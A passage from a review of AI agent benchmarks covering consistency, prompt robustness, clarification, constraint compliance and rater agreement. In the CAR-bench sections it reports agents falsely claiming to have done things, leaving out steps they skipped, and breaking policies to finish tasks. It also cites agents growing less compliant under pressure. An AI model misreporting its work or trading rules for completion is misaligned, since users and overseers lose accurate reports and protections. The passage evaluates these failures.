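The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe accuracy as concerning the rate of failures and reliability as concerning their nature.

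The score has risen slowly partly because of how it is calculated. Most models already coped well with tool failures and changed formats, so those components had little room to improve. Also, an agent with average accuracy $a$ can't have an outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 20% accuracy, 0 at 50% and 0.36 again at 80%. An agent that improves from 20% to 50% may therefore become less consistent because it now sometimes solves tasks it used to fail every time.

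These effects don't explain away the low outcome consistency of the newest models. The result also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents may be less consistent in use if developers choose a higher temperature to improve accuracy.

### When an agent fails every time

An agent that fails every task in every run has a perfect outcome consistency of 1. This isn't just a theoretical problem. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the study's online leaderboard, gives these scores for three of its four most consistent agents:

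| Accuracy | Same outcome | Same types of action | Same order of actions | Similar use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 34.7% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 71.5% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The agent with 20.0% accuracy has the highest outcome consistency, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues see the same effect on GAIA, where some models are more consistent on the hardest questions than on easy ones.

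The researchers designed the measure this way because, in their view, reliability is independent of capability, and a weak system can be reliable within its limits. Failures are also easier to debug when they always occur on the same tasks. The researchers ask testers to publish reliability scores alongside accuracy.

That is a reasonable defence of outcome consistency as one score among several. It is less convincing for the overall reliability score, which can rise when an agent gets worse at tasks it used to solve half the time. For a single measure of dependable success, pass^k is a better choice because it gives an agent that always fails a score of 0.

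Outcome consistency also treats all failures as the same result. If the dinner agent books nothing in one run and reserves a table for 80 in the next, the two runs count as consistent.

### Agents that operate a computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the causes of inconsistency in agents that work through a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Over ten runs of each task, a strong agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (pass@10) and about 36% every time (pass^10). It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

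To find out how much of this came from the models' own randomness, they ran three open models at temperature zero, with software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. Compared with ordinary sampling, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. If both the agent and its environment were fully repeatable, pass^1 and pass^3 would be equal, but pass^1 was still 8 to 13 points higher for these agents. The rest of the variation presumably came from the computer, for instance when a window opened slightly later and changed what the agent saw. Making the agents reuse a fixed plan didn't consistently help either.

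Small visual changes can cause failures. When the researchers changed how the environment looked but not the task, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 had a smaller drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

Unclear instructions were another cause. If a request has two reasonable readings and the checker accepts only one, an agent may pick the right reading in one run and the wrong one in the next. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the checker was looking for. In separate tests, they kept the original instructions but let the agent retry a failed task up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user. This is the pass^3 for each version:

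| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

An agent that retries only after a failure can't replace a correct result with a wrong one. The same was true in the early self-correction studies that used an answer key. An ordinary user would have to check every result to tell the agent when to retry.

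Clearer instructions make the comparison fairer, but they raise accuracy as well as consistency. Dividing pass^3 by pass^1 roughly separates the two, because it gives the share of single-run success that holds across all three runs. With the clearer instructions, this share rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude. Kimi solved more tasks but did not become more consistent, as its share went from 70% to 69%.

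### Rewording the request

Researchers tested the effects of rewording before agents became common. ParaRel (2021) expressed the same fact in several fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether a model filled in the same word each time. FormatSpread (2023) varied a prompt's formatting, such as separators and capitalization, but not its content, to find how widely a single model's accuracy could range.

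Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness as a ratio of accuracies:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with reworded prompts}}{\text{accuracy with original prompts}},\ 1\right).$$

GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated user was also told to keep up this style in later messages. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original tasks to 72% on the reworded ones scores 0.90, the ratio of the two. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA.

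The ratio can miss changes in individual tasks. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with the new wording, the results of four tasks have changed, but accuracy is 80% both times, so the agent scores a perfect 1. Also, because the score is capped at 1, a chance drop in accuracy between two sets of runs lowers it, but a chance rise leaves it at 1. Even an agent that isn't affected by wording will therefore tend to score slightly below 1. Comparing two sets of runs with the original wording would show how large this effect is.

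### IFEval++

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, avoid the first problem by scoring each task across all its versions. Their benchmark, IFEval++, published in December 2025, adds nine related prompts to each of IFEval's 541 originals. One original asks for a blog post about sleeping well with at least 400 words. Its relatives are of three kinds, with three prompts of each:

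- a rewording, such as a request for "a blog-style article" of the same length
- the same request with an extra constraint that doesn't count towards the score, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs
- a request with a changed constraint or task, such as a length of around 450 words

A model passes only if it meets the scored constraints in all ten prompts. Dong and colleagues call this measure reliable@10. It resembles pass^10, but each of the ten runs uses a different prompt.

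Language models wrote the new prompts, so some could have been contradictory or failed to match the program that scores the responses. A second model checked each prompt using the scoring program's code. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught all but three. Naturally occurring flaws may be harder to spot, but the checker also flagged some of IFEval's original prompts, and many of those were flawed or ambiguous.

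These are the results for four of the 46 models. Each of the three middle columns gives the share of tasks where the model passed the original prompt and all three related prompts of one kind.

| Model | Original prompt only | With rewordings | With an extra constraint | With a changed constraint or task | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
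| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The abstract's figure of a performance drop of up to 61.8% is the relative drop for Qwen3 0.6B, which lost 36 percentage points. Only three of the nine new prompts are rewordings, so the drop is less about wording than it first appears. The other six ask for something different, and some may be harder. When models had to succeed on the three rewordings as well as the original, GPT-5 dropped 5.5 points and Llama only 3.2.

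Some drop is inevitable because each of the ten prompts is another chance to fail. GPT-5 passes 95.9% of individual prompts, so if its failures were independent, it would pass all ten 66% of the time. It actually scores 78.4%, which means its failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

The stricter score can still change how models rank. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten. In a pilot test with Qwen3 8B, even changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many replies fail.

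### Stable averages and changing answers

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compare a model's answers to individual questions across different versions of a prompt. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where the answers differ, even if the model's overall accuracy is about the same. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions lead to different answers.

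One study tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions. For the medical questions in Med-HALT, the versions differed only in the order of the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, which varied by less than half a percentage point between versions. But Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%.

A wrong answer can do more harm when a model gives it consistently. On a question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B's answer changed with the order of the options, so a doctor who asked twice might notice that it was unreliable. Llama 3 8B Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, so asking again would have made the mistake more convincing. Errors on Med-HALT were often inconsistent, while most errors on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions,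 were consistent.

Ganesh and colleagues also let models look up information in Wikipedia. This made the models more accurate but added a new source of inconsistency, because different wordings of a question could retrieve different documents.

Ambiguity can rise as a tester tries more versions, since each one is another chance for an answer to change. The researchers therefore also calculate the chance that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer, which doesn't automatically fall as versions are added. The models date from 2021 to 2024, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but a stable average can hide changing answers in a model of any age.

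### Is the model inconsistent, or the marking?

Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much apparent sensitivity to wording comes from crude answer matching. Suppose the answer key for a question about the number of dinner guests is "8", and the model writes "8" in response to one wording and "eight people" in response to another. A program that looks for an exact match marks the second answer wrong, so the model appears sensitive to wording even though it gave the same answer twice.

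The results from Rabanser and colleagues fit this explanation to some extent. Several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, which compares short answers with a key and allows only for some differences in format. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, which checks the final state of a database, so the agent's phrasing can't affect the result. Rabanser and colleagues' own explanation is that GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, so a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different web search. Because the two benchmarks differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Rescoring the same GAIA answers with a judge that accepts "eight people" for "8" would show how much of the drop remained.

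Answer matching can't explain the prompt multiplicity results, because the researchers didn't have the models write answers. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each listed option and took the most likely one as its answer. However, a model's preference among listed options may change more easily than an answer it would write freely. IFEval++ doesn't compare answers with a key either, but its strict checks can fail a reply over formatting. The objection is a good reason to distrust paraphrase tests that depend on exact answers, but it doesn't account for all the evidence.

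### When two prompts mean the same thing

A paraphrase test also depends on the new prompt asking for the same thing as the old one, which is hard to guarantee. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, the original prompt asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version reads "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris". The second question is easier because it names both the country and the city.

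In another example, a customer would "like to depart after 11 AM" and will have three checked bags. A reworded version asks for "nothing before 11 AM" and mentions three bags without saying that they are checked. A preference has become a firm condition, and the agent no longer knows whether to add luggage to the booking. If it then makes a different booking, it may be responding sensibly to a different request. (This example comes from a stronger level of rewording than the one behind the main results.)

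Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether their automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning. They used paraphrases only where they had no alternative, and otherwise reordered the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. Reordering almost never changes what a question asks, so it gives cleaner evidence, but it doesn't show how a model handles differences in how people write.

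To check whether two versions of a prompt mean the same thing, a tester can ask several people what result each version requires, and keep only the pairs for which everyone gives the same answer to both. No test can prove that two natural-language sentences mean exactly the same thing to every reader, but this one would catch some differences. For the dinner agent, people might write down the date, the number of guests and the price limit. Their answers would reveal the missing luggage and the change from a preference to a condition. They wouldn't reveal the problem in the Eiffel Tower example, where both versions have the same answer but one is easier to solve, so the tester also needs to check whether one version gives away part of the solution.

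### When variation is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a creative writing assistant that produces the same story every time, which would be consistent but not very useful. They suggest that testers leave out measures that don't fit an application. An agent that can reach a result in several ways may also cope better when one route is blocked, although its work is harder to audit.

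Variation also helps when a program can check the output, because extra attempts can raise the score only if the replies differ. Dong and colleagues had models write several replies to each IFEval++ prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any reply met the constraints. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3 4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one.

Users often want some parts of a result to vary and others to stay fixed. The dinner agent could suggest a different restaurant every month, as long as it kept to the price limit each time. A test for this agent should measure how consistently it keeps to the limit and ignore which restaurant it chooses.

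## Tests that measure several of the capabilities together

An agent planning a dinner might ask how many guests are coming but then overlook the €200 limit. If the four capabilities always rose and fell together, one test could replace separate tests of each. Separate benchmarks can't show whether they do, because they use different tasks and models. Two benchmarks from 2026 score several of the capabilities on the same tasks. In one, stronger models tend to do better on every capability it scores. In the other, missing information in the request can severely reduce performance on one capability while barely affecting another.

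### An assistant in a car

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, test a voice assistant for drivers. The agent has 58 tools, for jobs such as planning routes, opening windows and sending email, and it must follow 19 policies. One of them says that the agent must check the weather before it opens the sunroof, and get the driver's explicit consent if the weather is bad. Code checks 12 of the policies and a model judge checks the other seven. A simulated user plays the driver in three kinds of task:

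- 100 ordinary tasks, such as changing the destination to Paris and adding a charging stop where the battery will reach 20%
- 90 impossible tasks, where the researchers have removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data that the task needs, and the agent passes by admitting that it can't do what the driver wants
- 50 ambiguous tasks, where the agent has to find out what the driver means before it acts

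Unlike in HiL-Bench, where only the user could fill the gaps, the agent here must first try to fill them itself, using the policies, the driver's exact words, stored preferences, default rules and the state of the car, in that order. It may ask only if two or more valid options remain. If the driver says "close the window" and only one window is open, the agent should close that one. If the driver says "open the window" and nothing indicates how far, it should ask. An agent fails if it acts too early and gets the wrong result, or if it asks for something it could have looked up.

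The table shows results for six of the twelve models. Each cell gives pass@3, then pass^3.

| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous | Average pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% → 80% | 71% → 48% | 68% → 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 88% → 66% | 82% → 60% | 68% → 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 61% | 81% → 57% | 70% → 42% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% → 67% | 74% → 52% | 66% → 38% | 52% |
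| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 57% | 45% → 31% | 46% → 22% | 37% |
| xLAM-2 32B | 42% → 26% | 32% → 11% | 16% → 12% | 16% |

GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks in at least one run but only 36% in every run. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 46% in every run.

Across all twelve models, pass^3 scores on ordinary and ambiguous tasks have a correlation of about 0.9. Much of this correlation comes from the gap in scores between the weakest and strongest models. Among the strong models, the ranking changes with the type of task. In single runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76% and 77% of ordinary tasks, but GPT-5 scored 11 percentage points higher on impossible tasks and 10 points lower on ambiguous ones.

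Narrow training can also widen the gap between a model's scores on different kinds of tasks. xLAM-2's developers trained it on τ-bench conversations, which resemble the ordinary tasks. In single runs of the ordinary tasks, it scored 38%, close to the 39% scored by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. But it solved only about half as many of the impossible and ambiguous tasks as GPT-OSS-120B did.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated driver. Kirmayr and colleagues inspected every failure in five GPT-5 runs of each task. They found simulator errors in 12 of the 500 runs on ordinary tasks (2.4%), 7 of the 250 on ambiguous tasks (2.8%) and 22 of the 450 on impossible tasks (4.9%, though the paper gives 6.1%). A task counts towards pass^5 only if all five runs succeed, so a single simulator error can make it fail. These errors alone lowered GPT-5's pass^5 by 6 points on ordinary tasks,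 8 on ambiguous ones and 9 on impossible ones.

### Finishing the task and keeping the rules

Kirmayr and colleagues describe a tension between completion and compliance, in which models put the driver's request ahead of the policies. GPT-5 often chose the fastest route without offering the alternatives a policy requires. It checked the weather before opening the sunroof in some runs and skipped the check in others, so it could follow the rule but didn't do so reliably. Acting too early accounted for about 80% of its persistent failures on ordinary tasks and about 90% on ambiguous ones.

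On the impossible tasks, the same tension led to false or incomplete reports. GPT-4.1 often told the driver it had done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 did this less, but it frequently didn't mention a step it couldn't carry out, such as checking the weather when the weather tool was missing.

A benchmark that checks only the end result can count a run as a success even if the agent made mistakes along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rescored three models' τ-bench runs with six further requirements, including whether the agent followed policy, described the policy correctly and reported only data it had seen. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed at least one requirement. Before the rescoring, the models solved between 18% and 58% of tasks in all four runs. Afterwards, the range was 2% to 24%, and the models' ranking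 had changed.

Those figures probably overstate the harm, because leaving a question unanswered disqualifies a run just as breaking a refund rule does. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the three agents. But *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from a benchmark that pressures agents, for instance with urgency or an appeal to authority. Agents that kept succeeding under pressure often became much less compliant.

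Rabanser and colleagues found the highest compliance in each provider's most capable models, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both findings can be true, because a more capable model may break fewer rules overall and still break one when that is the easiest way to finish a particular task. To see the second effect, a tester has to keep the task the same and change what the agent knows about it.

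### The same task with different things missing

*AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, measures several of the capabilities together with 48 command-line and office tasks. Each task has seven versions. One is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. For example, the complete version of one task is a request for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal is a request for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file but contains no instruction for what to do with it.

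Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, each limited to five minutes. Programs checked completion and compliance separately, and a run counted as a success only if it passed both checks.

| What is unclear | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
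| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Unclear goals lowered completion the most, by 57 points on average, while compliance stayed above 92%. Unclear context lowered completion almost as much and added the most tokens, about 67,000 per run. The researchers suggest that agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73, so a developer who recorded only completion would miss most of the harm.

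The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. The first column below gives each model's average success rate across the four harnesses when the request was complete. The other columns cover the six incomplete versions.

| Model | Success, complete request | Success, incomplete request | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% |
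| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 39.9% | 11.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 32.4% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models narrowly took first and second place on complete requests but came fourth and fifth on incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on incomplete requests, but GLM-5.3 was slightly more likely to succeed three times in a row. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol solved far fewer incomplete tasks at least once but solved more of them on every attempt.

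### The harness as part of the agent

Ji and colleagues had already found that one model asked three times as often in one harness as in another. *AM-Bench* tests every combination of its models and harnesses, and it shows that a harness that helps one model often doesn't help others. On incomplete requests, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A third harness, NanoBot, had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but the best of all 20 combinations was GLM-5.3 in NanoBot, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.9% in the same harness.

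The harness had an even larger effect on how often agents asked for clarification. On incomplete requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. Most of the difference between harnesses comes from NullClaw, whose agents asked in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Without NullClaw, the choice of model affected asking more than the choice of harness did. NullClaw's agents also asked more often when the request was complete, so some of their extra questions were unnecessary.

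These results limit the rankings in the table above, which average over four harnesses that few users would choose between at random.

### Rules the agent never saw

*AM-Bench* scores compliance against the rules in the complete request, even in versions where the agent never received them. One task is to find times for a meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints omits the prohibition and the warnings, and its request tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens a validation packet in this version fails the compliance check even though it followed its instructions.

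The 4.7% compliance rate is therefore roughly a measure of what can happen when a user forgets to mention a rule or, as in this example, unknowingly points the agent towards forbidden material. It does not measure whether these agents obey constraints. The 98.7% rate for complete requests is much better evidence of that, at least when the tool descriptions repeat the warning.

The version with ambiguous constraints is harder to interpret. In the meeting task, it still forbids "clearly" secret material but describes the validation packet as necessary for the final submission. A careful worker might open the packet in good faith, or might ask first. Agents asked for clarification in only 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints, and broke a rule in more than half.

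Testing unstated rules can be useful because people expect an assistant to respect some limits without being told. Few users would think to tell an assistant not to read their passwords when asking it to schedule a meeting. But the score should cover only rules that most people would infer from the situation, and the request shouldn't invite the assistant to break them.

### Questions that nobody answered

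Agents in *AM-Bench* could ask questions, but nobody replied. An agent that sensibly stopped to wait for an answer counted as unfinished, which lowers the completion figures, particularly for missing goals. Most unfinished work has another cause, though, because agents asked questions in under a third of runs even when the goal was missing.

To estimate what a reply would have been worth, the researchers took each run in which an agent had asked and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task. If the agent failed after asking, but succeeded in two of its three complete runs, the failed run would count as 0.67. The estimated gain is

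$$\text{gain} = \text{ask rate} \times (S_{\text{complete}} - S_{\text{asked}})$$

where both success rates are averages over the runs that contained a question. $S_{\text{asked}}$ is the observed rate and $S_{\text{complete}}$ is the rate for the matching complete requests. With missing goals, agents asked in 31.8% of runs and the difference was about 76 points, which gives a gain of 24 points.

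| What is unclear | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal, and a reply might have nearly tripled their success in those cases. They asked least often when the constraints were unclear, although compliance was worst in those versions. This is likely because agents can finish a task without knowing its constraints, but not without knowing its goal. If so, a clarification test that only removes information needed to finish will overestimate how often an agent asks for permission.

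The estimates are probably too high. They assume that any question, however narrow, gets the agent all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. They also don't count any rules the agent broke before asking. In HiL-Bench, where each question got only the information it asked for, agents did far worse when they had to ask than when they had full information. On the other hand, the Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode, and agents may ask more when someone is there to reply.

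An advantage of this method is that every agent gets the same hypothetical reply, with no simulated user who might volunteer a missing detail or misread a question. This makes it suitable for comparing how often agents ask when asking could help. Testing whether they ask the right question and use the answer still requires someone to reply.

### Self-correction beside the other three

There is very little evidence on whether agents that correct their own mistakes also ask good questions, keep to constraints or behave consistently. Neither CAR-bench nor *AM-Bench* scores self-correction. CAR-bench checks the state of the car after every turn and fails an agent for a wrong action even if the agent reverses it, because a window that opens unexpectedly could distract the driver.

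*SecondChance* (2026) studies errors in runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It records separately whether the agent corrected the error, whether the correction lasted, and whether the agent followed policy, told the user or made any false claims. A complete recovery must include telling the user, so a dinner-booking agent that moved a reservation from the wrong night to the right one without saying so would have corrected its mistake but not fully recovered. The test measures both self-correction and compliance, which a score for the final booking alone can't do.

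*When to Intervene?* (2026) compares agents' recovery from errors with their task completion. Agents that fully recovered finished more tasks, while those that partly recovered did about as well as those that didn't recover at all. Easy tasks make both recovery and completion more likely, however, so this link doesn't prove that better self-correction would lead to more finished tasks. The study also covers 613 pairs of errors, each pair from a single task. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when the earlier one was of the same type, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. This suggests that agents reuse a repair that has just worked, but some types of error are also easier to fix than others.

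*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that tests of systems that act on the outside world should measure recoverability. To connect recoverability with the other capabilities, a benchmark would need to report fix and break rates for an agent's actions on the same tasks where it measures asking for clarification, constraint compliance and consistency.

### One score or a profile

CAR-bench ranks models by a combined score, their average pass^3 over the three kinds of task. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are within two points of one another on this average, but their results on individual task types differ by up to eight points.

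A model with a high average score can still do poorly on one type of task. Suppose a carmaker sets hypothetical minimums, requiring an assistant to solve at least 55% of the impossible tasks and 40% of the ambiguous ones every time. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest average but misses the minimum for impossible tasks, and GPT-5, which ranks second, misses the one for ambiguous tasks. Only GPT-5.2, which ranks third, meets both. The carmaker should be cautious about this result, because GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5 by only three ambiguous tasks.

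An average also lets a strength offset a weakness. That may be acceptable for speed and cost, but it makes little sense for a rule against spending the user's money. *AM-Bench* avoids the problem by counting a run as a success only if it is both complete and compliant. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average.

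*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to banks. The working draft proposes a standard document for each agent a bank uses. The document states how independently and in what setting the agent works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. It reports test results separately, with no combined score. It also sets floors, or minimum conditions the agent must meet, and failing a safety floor blocks the document however good the average performance is.

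One of their examples is a coding agent that may request changes to the bank's software but may not approve them. The minimum requirements include attempting no catastrophic action during the test and a set level of ability to recognise when a task is outside the agent's remit. The document is valid for a month or until the model, the tools or the controls change materially. It covers a particular installation, including the harness, rather than a model in general, which fits what *AM-Bench* found about combinations.

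Under the proposal, a bank can support each part of its description with its own documents, its own tests or tests by an independent assessor. The overall evidence level is again the lowest level among the parts, so an independent check of the controls can't make up for an untested claim about the agent's autonomy.

A long profile doesn't give buyers a single ranking of agents, and a seller can quote whichever score looks best. Floors partly solve this problem, because a buyer can rule out every agent that fails any of them and rank the rest by one measure, such as completion or price. For dinner agents, the floors might cover the price limit and asking about missing guests, and the ranking could depend on how often each agent gets a table.

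The difficult part is then setting the floors. Hsu and colleagues give no figure for how well the coding agent must recognise the limits of its remit, and they list the number of test runs as an open question. The number of runs matters for a floor such as "no attempted catastrophic action", because an agent with a 1% chance of attempting one in each run would pass a test of 50 runs about 61% of the time and a test of 300 runs about 5% of the time.

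## Agreement among human raters, model judges and answer keys

Whether an agent meets a minimum such as "asks about missing guests in 90% of runs" depends on how the runs are marked. Someone has to decide whether the request was unclear, whether the agent's question was useful, and whether a change to the plan corrected a mistake. Careful people can disagree about all of these. If the agent writes "Booked for this Friday, shout if that's wrong", one rater may count that as asking for clarification and another as an announcement. If the user asked for a friendly confirmation, "All set, see you at eight!" may seem warm to one rater and curt to another.

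*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) describes complex instruction following as an ill-defined task, because many outputs are acceptable and no fixed standard separates success from failure. A tester therefore has to measure the reliability of the marking as well as the model's performance.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If two people read 100 transcripts and decide whether the agent handled an unclear request acceptably in each, their percentage agreement is the number of transcripts on which their verdicts match.

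| | Second rater: pass | Second rater: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: pass | 85 | 5 |
| First rater: fail | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 transcripts, or 90%. But each of them passes 90 of the 100, and two people who passed 90% at random, without reading anything, would also agree most of the time. Both would pass a transcript 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1% of the time, which adds up to 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

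$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa is much lower than the 90% agreement because the categories are lopsided. If the raters had both passed 45 transcripts, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. In a more extreme example from *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), one label covers 95% of the items, so two raters would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Agent tests often have lopsided categories because a good agent passes most tasks and the tester wants to catch the rare failure. Of the 15 transcripts in the table above that at least one rater failed,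 both raters failed only five.

Accurate raters can still have a low kappa. If two raters each judge 95% of transcripts correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree 90.5% of the time, however many transcripts deserve a pass. But their kappa is 0.81 when half of the transcripts deserve a pass and 0.45 when 95% do. Kappas from test sets with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare, and testers should publish the full table of verdicts.

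Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items. For the 100 transcripts, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also weigh disagreements by size. On a five-point scale for tone, a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

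By convention, an alpha above 0.67 indicates acceptable reliability and one above 0.80 indicates good reliability, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. These thresholds don't depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong verdict would be.

### Careless ratings and defensible ones

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them was careless. For example, a rater might skim a long transcript and miss a question the agent asked in its fourth message. A second look or a second rater fixes this kind of mistake. But raters can also read the same transcript closely and disagree because they apply different, reasonable standards. In that case, a majority vote hides that a sizeable minority judged the transcript differently.

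Averaging several people's ratings reduces the effect of careless mistakes. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found that single human ratings had a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. With three raters per text, the standard formula puts the reliability of the average at about 0.74 to 0.78.

Repeating the rating can also improve agreement. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier use, the experts' kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Much of the early disagreement could evidently be removed, although a second round can also make raters agree more without making them more accurate.

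A tester can investigate why raters disagree by having the same people rate some transcripts twice. Raters who contradict their own earlier verdicts were careless or unsure. If two raters both repeat their verdicts and still differ, they are probably applying different standards. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that studies of language models often leave out repeat ratings.

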